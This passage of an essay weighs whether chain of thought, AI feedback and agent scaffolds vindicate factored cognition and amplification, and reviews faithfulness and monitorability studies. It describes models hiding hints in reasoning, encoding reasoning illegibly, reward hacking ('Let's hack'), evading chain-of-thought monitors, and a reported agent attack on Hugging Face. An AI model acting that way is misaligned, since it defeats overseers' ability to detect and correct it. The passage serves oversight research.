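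Different aspects of these students' alignment therefore changed in different ways. The comparison also leaves out the teacher, so it doesn't show whether the students inherited the extra stereotyping or developed it while learning to reason. The difference would matter a great deal for an inductive argument, because only a loss between teacher and student counts against the distillation step.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds a safety gap between teacher and student models, and the size of the gap depends on which models are paired. Some teachers aligned particular students less well than smaller, less capable teachers did. But a model with 14 billion parameters lost between 48% and 57% of its general usefulness when it learned safety reasoning from a much weaker teacher with 1.5 billion.

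Christiano claimed only that distillation preserves alignment when the overseer is smart enough, so a failure with a weak teacher doesn't refute him. But if more capable teachers can be worse at the job, being smart enough involves more than general ability. The combined evidence makes it unsafe to assume that an aligned teacher produces an aligned student in a single round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that research on subliminal learning has concentrated on one round, and suggests studying whether traits survive several.

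### What a true partial test would involve

A fair test could be quite small, as long as it kept an overseer that improves with the model. Suppose the task is to review changes to a large program for security flaws. Ordinary programmers can't reliably tell a good review from a bad one, but security specialists can, and they have planted some of the flaws themselves. The experiment would go like this:

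1. A programmer compares two reviews with help from several copies of the current model. Each copy answers one smaller question, such as where a function gets its input or whether someone who hasn't logged in can reach it.
2. A reward model learns the programmer's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the next model on its scores.
3. The next model replaces the copies, and the process repeats for at least five rounds.
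4. After each round, specialists score the single model, the programmer's team and the newly trained model on cases that never enter the training. They score honesty about flaws separately from skill at finding them.

Comparing the team with the model it consists of would show whether amplification preserved alignment, and comparing the team with the newly trained model would show whether distillation did. The specialists could also test whether the overseer is smart enough by giving the team pairs of reviews in which one was written to hide a flaw.

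A steady loss of honesty is also easier to detect over several rounds than over the single round that Constitutional AI ran. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reports the flaws it finds 90% of the time and that each round reduces this rate to 96% of its previous value. After one round the rate is 86.4%, and researchers would need about 1,250 test cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. After five rounds the rate is about 73%, and roughly 80 cases per model would be enough.

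In a second version, the researchers would give the starting model a hidden bias, such as overlooking flaws in code from one supplier, without telling the programmers. If the bias faded over the rounds, the overseers would be correcting something they didn't know about, which would be strong evidence for Christiano's argument. If it persisted or grew, the researchers could train students from a different base model to test whether subliminal learning was the cause.

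The experiment also needs an ordinary AI judge as a control, with the same principles and amount of computation as the team, but without a programmer and without breaking questions into smaller ones. If the models it trained were as honest and skilful after five rounds as the team's models, that would be a very good result for AI feedback. It would also suggest that the team, which Christiano's argument depends on, was unnecessary.

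## Chain of thought read as factored cognition

Unlike AI feedback, a language model that writes out its reasoning usually breaks a question into parts, works through them in turn, and draws a conclusion from them. This looks a lot like factored cognition, and people sometimes group the two together. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, places chain-of-thought decomposition "within the broader framework of task decomposition" and presents it as a way to oversee a model's reasoning as well as improve it. If chain of thought is a version of factored cognition, then factored cognition has been extremely successful, because developers now train many of their strongest models to reason this way.

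Nearly all careful thinking breaks problems into parts. Someone who multiplies 23 by 14 in their head might work out 230, then 92, then 322. One person does every step with the whole problem in mind, and nobody else can inspect what passes between the steps. If that counted as factored cognition, Ought would have had little to propose, but its version also required context isolation, meaning that each step is done without seeing the whole problem.

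### One question answered in two ways

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no. The table lists the text available to the model at each step.

| Step | Chain of thought | Factored solution |
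|---|---|---|
| Find when The Shins formed | The question and the user's opinion | "When was the band The Shins formed?" |
| Find when Paramore formed | The question, the user's opinion and the first date | "When was the band Paramore formed?" |
| Compare the dates | The question, the user's opinion and both dates | The question, the user's opinion and both dates |

Both methods might produce the same words, that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes. But a model writing a chain of thought might give too early a date for Paramore because the user expects the answer to be no. A reader would see the wrong date, with no sign that the user's opinion had caused it. In the factored solution, the model can still get the date wrong, but not to please the user, because at that step it has no information about the user's opinion or what the date is for.

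This can be stated exactly. Let *b* be the user's opinion, *q*ᵢ a sub-question and *s*ᵢ the reply to it. If the sub-question doesn't mention the opinion, isolation guarantees that

P(*s*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ, *b*) = P(*s*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ)

so once the sub-question is fixed, the opinion makes no difference to the reply. A chain of thought has no such guarantee. Even in the factored solution, the opinion can still have an effect when the model chooses the sub-questions and when it puts the replies together.

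### What isolation is for

*Externalized reasoning oversight* (Tamera Lanham, 2022) proposed making language models think out loud and using their reasoning to supervise them. Software could scan the text for deception or plans to gain power, and block an action before the model took it. The proposal would require tests of whether the reasoning is "authentic", models that pass those tests, and a way to oversee what the models write.

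Lanham admitted that "authentic" was still vague. A commenter pointed out that people often rationalise decisions they have already made for other reasons, even in their own heads, and asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham hoped that tests would expose reasoning that hadn't caused the conclusion. She also thought that spreading the reasoning over separate contexts might make long chains of motivated reasoning less likely.

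Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, agreed with the general direction and defined authentic reasoning more precisely, as reasoning that is "legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusions". Ought was trying to achieve this through factored cognition, with individual steps that "don't share the larger context". He explained that Ought chose this approach because isolating the steps is a way to enforce completeness and causal responsibility, and because it scales to more complex tasks than a chain of thought that only adds to one text.

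Reasoning is complete if an overseer can see everything that influenced the result. If the model receives a single sentence about Paramore, it can use only that sentence and its general knowledge. Reasoning is causally responsible if the conclusion came from the stated steps, so that different steps would have led to a different conclusion. Isolation helps because a model that hasn't been given the main question can't work backwards from a favoured answer to it.

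Stuhlmüller was explaining how Ought's approach differed from chain of thought, so critics did not invent the isolation requirement after chain of thought succeeded. But isolation does not fully achieve what he wanted, because the model that combines the replies sees the original question, and a capable model may already know which band is older and ignore the dates. This is less of a problem when the whole task is too big for any one contributor, which is the kind of task Ought had in mind.

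Isolation also doesn't keep the text legible. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning in text in a way human readers can't interpret. Isolated copies of one model could in principle use such a code in their replies to each other, and an overseer would then see every message without understanding it.

### A direct comparison

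Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that included Lanham, compared three ways of getting a model to reason before it answers:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one continuous text.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes sub-questions and answers them, still in one continuous text.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes a list of sub-questions, and separate calls to the same model answer them. The model inserts the replies into any sub-questions that depend on them and continues until it has what it needs. A last call answers the original question using the list of sub-questions and replies.

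Chain-of-thought decomposition makes this experiment unusually informative because it looks like factored cognition but lacks the isolation. The model breaks the problem into explicit sub-questions, but it can see the whole problem when it answers each one.

The team used an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets had questions that need several facts or steps, one covered elementary science, and one had questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each method used worked examples based on the same 14 questions.

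Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, so the team measured faithfulness indirectly:

1. **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives its eventual answer after reading only a small part of the reasoning, the rest probably did little work. The score is roughly the area between a line at 100% and a curve showing how often the answer is already the same, so a higher score means the model relied on more of the text.
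2. **Corruption.** They had a model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the steps after it, and counted how often the final answer changed.
3. **Planted bias.** In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". The team measured how far accuracy changed, and checked samples of the reasoning to confirm that it didn't mention the bias.

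| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when the examples are always "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

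Chain of thought was the most accurate, and factored decomposition did best on every measure of faithfulness. The two barely differed on the "always A" test, where Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the small gain for factored decomposition to noise. But a wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought by 21 points, though the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, and lowered the accuracy of factored decomposition by less than half as much.

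Comparing neighbouring columns separates the effect of writing sub-questions from the effect of isolating them. Writing sub-questions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and isolating them lowered it by another 3.8. On truncation, sub-questions raised the score by 0.9 and isolation by 8.8. Sub-questions alone did not make the reasoning trustworthy when the user suggested a wrong answer. They made the loss of accuracy almost 8 points worse, and isolation then reduced it by about 20 points.

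Corruption is the exception, with sub-questions alone accounting for 19 of the 24 points by which factored decomposition beat chain of thought. This may be because a list of questions and answers makes clear how each answer bears on the conclusion. If the list gives 2004 as Paramore's date and someone changes it to 1990, the final answer almost has to change too. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because factored decomposition also plans its sub-questions in rounds, while the method that only adds sub-questions writes them one at a time.

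In the corruption test, a model may change its answer after a mistake because it depends on the written steps, which is what an overseer wants. But a careful reasoner who noticed the mistake would correct it and keep the original answer, and that would be scored as unfaithful. The truncation and suggested-answer results don't have this problem, and isolation made the biggest difference there.

Isolation also hurt performance. A model shown worked examples but given no room to reason scored 79.7%. Chain of thought improved on this by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by 2.1, so the factored method lost two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes left out context needed to answer them, then repeated the same question without success. A person delegating work can make the same mistake, which is harder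 to avoid when nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether better training would remove the trade-off, and they tested only one model, on questions it could mostly answer without help. Factored decomposition still partially implements factored cognition, since it isolates the sub-questions on a small scale. A plain chain of thought only resembles factored cognition, because it has no separate sub-tasks to isolate.

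The experiment shows why the results of one method can't be credited to the other. Someone could cite the 86% accuracy of chain of thought as a success for factored cognition, then cite the smaller effect of planted hints under factored decomposition as a reason to trust chains of thought. They would be describing a method with both properties, which none of the three methods tested had. Likewise, the failures of ordinary chains of thought are not evidence against factored cognition, because they occurred without the mechanism that was supposed to prevent them.

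### Are ordinary chains of thought faithful anyway?

Isolation might be unnecessary if models wrote faithful reasoning without it. Lanham summarized this experiment and a companion study, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, as showing that models sometimes relied on their written reasoning and sometimes ignored it, depending on the task and model size. But those models reasoned at length only because a prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and these models could differ in how much they rely on what they write.

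Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. When training rewarded the models for exploiting a hint, they used it more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

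Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models mentioned hints based on the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time when those hints had changed their answers, and this is the same kind of influence that was so harmful in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment.

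These percentages depend partly on how the chains of thought are classified. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It would therefore be unwise to rank models by small differences or to read much into a comparison between Young's figures and those of 2025. It is much safer to conclude that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that some do so far more than others.

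Planted hints are artificial, so the omissions may not matter in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes ways to look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, such as asking logically opposed questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore and when asked whether Paramore formed before The Shins, at least one of its arguments is wrong. If it argues differently each time to reach the same yes, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones in this study, but not entirely faithful.

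Even if models mentioned the hint 90% of the time, that would be a different kind of assurance from the one Ought wanted. A model writing a chain of thought sees the hint, and an overseer has to rely on the model to mention it. In a factored solution, the sub-questions don't include the hint, so the model has no hint to disclose when it answers them.

### When a model has to think out loud

There is another reason, unrelated to isolation, to expect chains of thought to be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that models can't do some tasks without writing their reasoning down.

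The argument rests on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer processes each word through a fixed number of layers. Information can move from earlier layers to later ones, but it can return to an earlier layer only if the model writes a word, which it then processes starting at the first layer. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each perform one step. The model needs ten passes through its layers, so it has to write something down at least nine times before it finishes.

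On sufficiently hard tasks, models have to write out some of their reasoning. People can usually understand it because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. They expect it to help with the most serious risks, since a complicated plan to sabotage a project or avoid detection probably takes a lot of reasoning.

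This meets part of Stuhlmüller's criterion in a different way. If the model couldn't have reached its conclusion without the text, the text is at least partly responsible for the conclusion. But the text may be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could write only harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part in its layers. The argument also doesn't apply to easy tasks. A model can compare the ages of two bands without writing anything, so whatever it does write may not contribute to its answer.

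Models may still tend to think out loud on tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but not robust, and they warn that a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

Some researchers have therefore shifted their target from faithfulness to monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning could detect misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These are close to Stuhlmüller's "legible" and "complete". A model can leave some influences out of its reasoning and still be fairly monitorable if it usually writes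 down the parts that would worry an overseer.

Monitorability might not last. Korbak and colleagues list several threats, including much more reinforcement learning, training pressure on the reasoning text, and new designs that let a model reason at length without words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding a further decline in some tests of the next version. Isolation would be more durable in one respect, because the program that runs the model enforces it regardless of what the model learns in training.

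### Legible reasoning was useful all the same

Although chains of thought are incomplete, reading them has helped people oversee models. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in which models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" when they were exploiting flaws in their reward or manipulating data. They also describe researchers finding faults in their own tests by reading what models wrote during them. OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

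The inquiries into the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are a good example from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and independent investigators had to work out what the agents were doing and why. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). The investigators needed more than a list of actions, which the transcripts provided, but they didn't need a complete account of every influence on every agent.

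Reading an incomplete chain of thought can be a very good way to discover misbehaviour that a model repeats, but a poor way to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a monitor catches misbehaviour only when the reasoning mentions it, and always does so then. If the reasoning mentions each instance 25% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of catching a model that misbehaves ten times is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The chance of catching a single decisive act is only 25%. If the model mentions one type of misbehaviour just 2% of the time, even ten repetitions give only an 18% chance of catching it.

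Reading a model's chain of thought can't reveal what the model never considers. In the discussion of Lanham's proposal, a critic argued that an AI might do great harm as a side effect of some large project, as people do when they destroy a habitat without intending to kill the animals in it. The AI's reasoning would contain no thought of harm, so an overseer would have to predict the consequences independently. Lanham replied that her proposal was aimed at reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that other failures would need other solutions. The objection applies equally to factored cognition, because an overseer who can inspect every sub-question may still not notice that one is missing.

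Defenders of factored cognition can fairly say that they wanted people to supervise AI through readable steps, and that people now do. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes monitoring as a powerful but fragile new tool for oversight. In 2022 it was far from obvious that the reasoning of the most capable systems would be readable at all. Several commenters on Lanham's proposal expected legible systems to struggle to compete with ones trained end to end.

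But isolation had no part in this success. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* was announced with the remark that reasoning models had "luckily" turned out to express their thoughts clearly enough to follow most of the time. Human training data and the limits of the Transformer are enough to explain this readability. Readable chains of thought were therefore about as likely whether or not isolation makes reasoning trustworthy, so they are almost no evidence either way. The evidence for isolation comes from 2023 work on factored decomposition, which far fewer people cite.

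Lanham has a better claim to vindication. She named chain of thought as the method, did not require isolation, and proposed reading the reasoning for the kind of misconduct that monitors now look for. But she made the approach conditional on showing that the reasoning is authentic, which nobody has yet done for ordinary chains of thought.

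## Agent scaffolds and sub-agents read as factored cognition

Unlike a chain of thought, many AI agents have separate sub-tasks that can be isolated. These agents are built around a scaffold, which is code that splits up work, calls tools and passes results between model calls. In some scaffolds, one model call delegates part of the job to another, often called a sub-agent. The sub-agent starts with only the context it has been sent, much like Ought's contributors. Good results from such systems could therefore be evidence for factored cognition, or at least for its capability claim.

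They could also result from extra computation. A system with ten sub-agents does far more computing than a single agent, so, like the critiques of critiques, it needs a control that uses the same amount of compute.

### The exchange of 2023

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano called language model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant agents made of parts that solve tasks people can understand and communicate in ways people can understand. He gave several reasons:

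- At each step the agent does what a person would approve of, so nobody has to give it a measurable goal that it could game.
- Better agents reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models, which he thought less likely to be deceptive.
- Splitting a task into simple parts makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and to intervene.

In a footnote, he pointed to his 2015 and 2016 descriptions of such agents and admitted that he was mostly "feeling proud of my picture holding up well".

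A critic who posts as habryka replied that Auto-GPT, a scaffold that prompts a model repeatedly to pursue a goal, "does not actually work". He also wanted to "separate prompt-engineering from factored cognition". Factored cognition, as he used the term, meant starting a separate process to solve a sub-problem and passing its result back up. He had been looking for a task where this beat good prompting, and knew of none that wasn't extremely gerrymandered. Christiano agreed that complex agents added only a little value at the time, but expected them to become important soon if trends continued.

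Another commenter offered *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft using GPT-4. Its scaffold picks new tasks, stores working code in a library of skills, and shows the model its errors so it can try again. The commenter noted that the parts of the scaffold made a measurable difference. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further with reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding.

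*Voyager* is good evidence that scaffolds can matter, but much weaker evidence for factored cognition, because a saved program or an error message can help a model whether or not it sees the wider problem.

Others asked about amplification directly. An April 2023 post that links to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* is titled "Should AutoGPT update us towards researching IDA?" (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification). But Christiano himself thought Auto-GPT had caught on before it worked in practice, so at that point people could learn little from it beyond its resemblance to IDA.

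### Better division of labour, or more tokens?

The system in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) works on a natural task. A lead agent plans how to research a user's question, then starts sub-agents that search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. On a question about who sits on the boards of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the lead agent split the work into tasks for sub-agents and the system found the answers, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed.

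Willison had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble, but wrote that this account had changed his mind. He could reasonably conclude that such systems are useful, but why they are useful is less clear, because Anthropic says they work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent.

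Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. This is a correlation on a different test from the one that showed the 90.2% gain, so it doesn't show that tokens produced 80% of that gain. Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent would have done with the larger budget.

An invented example shows why that missing comparison matters. Suppose the single agent succeeds 40% of the time, so a 90.2% improvement takes the system to about 76%. Going from 4 to 15 times the tokens of a chat is about 1.9 doublings. If each doubling adds 10 percentage points for any method, the extra tokens account for 19 of the 36 points gained, and the division of labour could account for the other 17. If each doubling adds 20 points, the extra tokens account for the whole gain.

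A defender can reply that a single agent couldn't have used the extra tokens well, because its context would have filled up. If so, the sub-agents made the extra work possible. A fair control would run the single agent about four times, from scratch each time, and have a final call combine the reports. If the sub-agents still did better, the improvement would have come from dividing up the question.

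Each sub-agent has its own context so that the system can fit in more work, not to keep sub-agents from knowing what the work is for. Anthropic found that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" left too much out. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by telling each sub-agent more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the same difficulty with sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and it is a drawback of isolation. Anthropic also considers such systems a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others.

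### What sub-calls add

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, come closer to the comparison missing from Anthropic's account. They wanted models to handle texts too long to read at once. A program stores the text as a variable and at first gives the main model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can send any part to another model call. Results stay in variables, and the main model sees only short extracts of what its code prints.

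They also tested a version in which the main model could write code but not make sub-calls. The table gives results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls. Scores are out of 100, and costs are averages per task.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only | Code and sub-calls | Gain from sub-calls | Cost without and with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 4.0 | $0.18, $0.11 |
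| BrowseComp-Plus: questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 3.3 | $0.44, $0.99 |
| OOLONG: labelling nearly every entry in a list, then combining the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 20.0 | $0.37, $0.43 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: the same for nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 14.1 | $0.69, $0.33 |

Nearly all of the 91-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from letting the model search the documents with code, since they were far too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Without the code-only version, someone could credit the whole gain to sub-calls. Sub-calls helped most on the two tasks where the answer depends on almost every line, which is where one would expect splitting up the work to help.

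The OOLONG result is the best answer to habryka's challenge. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points, or 10 questions out of 50, for about 16% more money, so extra spending is unlikely to explain the gain. On OOLONG-Pairs, the version with sub-calls scored higher and cost less. These aren't exact equal-compute comparisons, because the sub-calls went to a cheaper model and costs varied a lot between tasks. A run with sub-calls on OOLONG cost about three times as much as a plain GPT-5 answer ($0.14), so a vote among three plain answers would have been a useful further control.

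The benefit also depended on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, sub-calls raised the OOLONG score from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered CodeQA from 66.0 to 56.0. Access to sub-calls wasn't enough by itself. GPT-5 scored only 40.0 on OOLONG in an agent that could call other models but held the whole text in its own context.

Ought uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. Here the model writes the recipe, and a person could read it. But a few lines of code can start a model call for every pair of entries in a list, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. A reviewer could check the code and a sample of the calls, but could not realistically read everything that passes between the models.

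### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme decomposition so far. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In an earlier study, models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks.

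The system, called MAKER, gives each model call a single move:

1. The program sends a model the current position and the information it needs for one move.
2. The model returns a move and the position that follows from it.
3. The program throws away answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a badly formed answer often contains other mistakes.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
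5. The winning position goes to the next call.

If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 0.99. With *k* = 1, which means accepting the first answer, the system would probably fail within the first hundred moves. With *k* = 3, it has about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With *k* = 4, the chance is about 99%, using roughly four calls per move.

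Spending the same computation on whole solutions would not work nearly as well. At 99% accuracy per move, a solution of even 1,000 moves would be entirely correct only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote among complete solutions would almost never include a correct one. Meyerson and colleagues reach the same conclusion from formulas for how much computation larger sub-tasks require. Extra computation alone can't explain the benefit of decomposition here, because correcting errors at each move makes that computation useful.

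But this is close to the kind of task that habryka wanted to exclude. A short ordinary program solves the puzzle perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to study how models carry out very long tasks, and they defined the steps in advance. Much of the difficulty in making a transit plan would be finding the steps. MAKER is therefore a partial implementation of factored cognition with the same limitation as the toy experiments of 2018, in which the researchers also supplied the decomposition.

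For safety, it matters more that the vote can't correct a mistake most copies share. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct result to about 16%, and requiring a bigger lead reduces it further.

### What the systems leave untested

The table compares the three systems on what a test of factored cognition needs.

| System | Isolated contexts | Checks on steps | Equal-compute baseline | Safety property measured |
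|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Separate, but the lead agent decides how much to share | Agents assess their own search results; graders assess final reports | None | None |
| *Recursive Language Models* | Sub-calls see only what the main model's code sends | None built in, though people can read the code | Approximate, from the version without sub-calls | None |
| MAKER | Each call sees only what it needs for one move | A vote among copies on every move | By calculation | None; finishing without errors is a measure of reliability |

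All three are closer to factored cognition than a chain of thought is, because each can assign part of a problem to a sub-agent without showing it the rest. MAKER does this most strictly, and it shows that sub-agents can complete a very long task together even when each sees almost none of it. This supports the capability claim, at least when someone already knows how to divide the work.

Isolation was meant to let people inspect each step, but they mostly don't. Ought wanted steps small enough for people to supervise, whereas one of Anthropic's sub-agents may make 10 or 15 tool calls before it condenses its findings for the lead agent. If it leaves out something important, the lead agent may have no way to tell, like the labellers in the book-summary experiment who saw only summaries of summaries. Anthropic monitors patterns in how its agents make decisions and interact, but to protect users'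 privacy it doesn't monitor the contents of individual conversations. By looking at which sources the system chose, people testing it noticed that early versions preferred content farms to authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. This is a small example of useful human oversight, but it didn't depend on isolation.

The evidence does give some support to one premise of Christiano's safety argument, that better agents allow developers to rely on weaker models. Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were enough for their task, and Zhang and colleagues got good results using GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. Neither experiment addressed whether a system built from weaker models is less likely to deceive people.

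*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and a co-author, draws a much bigger safety conclusion. It argues that the arrival of these agents should cut the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that someone develops human-level AI, by about a factor of ten. Going from 20% to 2%, for example, requires a likelihood ratio of about 12. That is as much evidence as passing two independent direct tests of safety, each with the ratio of 3.5 used in the earlier illustration. The rise of a safer kind of system could in principle justify such a change. But the case rests on arguments about how language agents should behave, and developers could lose the benefits by training the agents to maximise results.

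A direct test would give the same model the same token budget in four arrangements:

- One agent works on the whole task.
- Several agents each attempt the whole task, and a final call combines their answers.
- Sub-agents each do part of the task but can see all of it.
- Sub-agents each do part of the task and see only that part.

Comparing the second and third arrangements would show what dividing the work adds, and comparing the third and fourth would show what hiding the context adds. The researchers should also plant a misleading suggestion in the main task, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, to see whether isolation still makes reasoning more trustworthy when agents do the work.

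They would also have to check that the sub-agents are isolated, because those that can write to the same files or use the same online tools could pass each other information outside the scaffold.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2023, Christiano and habryka both made predictions that people can now check, although neither set a deadline or named a test. The verdicts below are judgements as of late 2026.

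| Prediction | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between immediate answers and chain of thought, tool use or decomposition will keep growing | Christiano | Probably right for the group as a whole |
| There is a 50% chance that hiding context will obviously help about as much as chain of thought | Christiano | Unresolved |
| Models trained end to end will still use reasoning steps and tools that people can at least superficially understand | Christiano | Right so far, with signs of strain |
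| End-to-end training will make only a marginal difference to performance | Christiano | Probably wrong |
| End-to-end training will increase and make a big difference | habryka | Probably right |
| Chains of thought will become less faithful, and reasoning inside the model will take over | habryka | Mixed on the first part, not so far on the second |

The first prediction covers three techniques at once. A later commenter supported it with links to work on the growing advantage of chain of thought and on tools becoming more useful to larger models. Both trends could hold even if decomposition added nothing, so confirming the prediction gives little support to factored cognition.

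Christiano and habryka disagreed most clearly about end-to-end training, which adjusts a model according to its final results. Zhang and colleagues say reasoning models have become the fundamental way of using language models, and developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce them. This favours habryka. Christiano could fairly reply that these models still write out steps that people can mostly follow, as he expected, even though OpenAI's recent ones have become harder to monitor.

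Christiano and habryka disagreed less about faithfulness than it seems. Christiano also expected chains of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because better models can answer them without writing anything down. The later commenter thought habryka's prediction had largely proved wrong, since models are still bad at combining several facts internally. Habryka answered that models need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025.

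The 50% forecast is the most relevant to factored cognition and the hardest to score. Christiano gave even odds that "context-hiding decomposition obviously improves performance by an amount comparable to chain of thought". It did not on the questions that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, where chain of thought improved accuracy three times as much. On OOLONG, sub-calls added 20 points, but GPT-5 was already reasoning in every version of the experiment, so the gain from chain of thought wasn't measured. Anthropic's result can't settle the forecast either, because the multi-agent system could use more tokens. Even a clear outcome would reveal little about Christiano's judgement, since a forecast of 50% is equally far from both answers.

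He had no strong view about more complex decompositions "unless context length is a serious limitation". That qualification has held up well, since the clearest gains from sub-calls have come on long inputs, where a single model struggles to attend to everything at once. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to keep giving sub-agents fresh contexts, but no particular reason to keep the sub-tasks small enough for a person to check.

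## Process reward models read as process-based supervision

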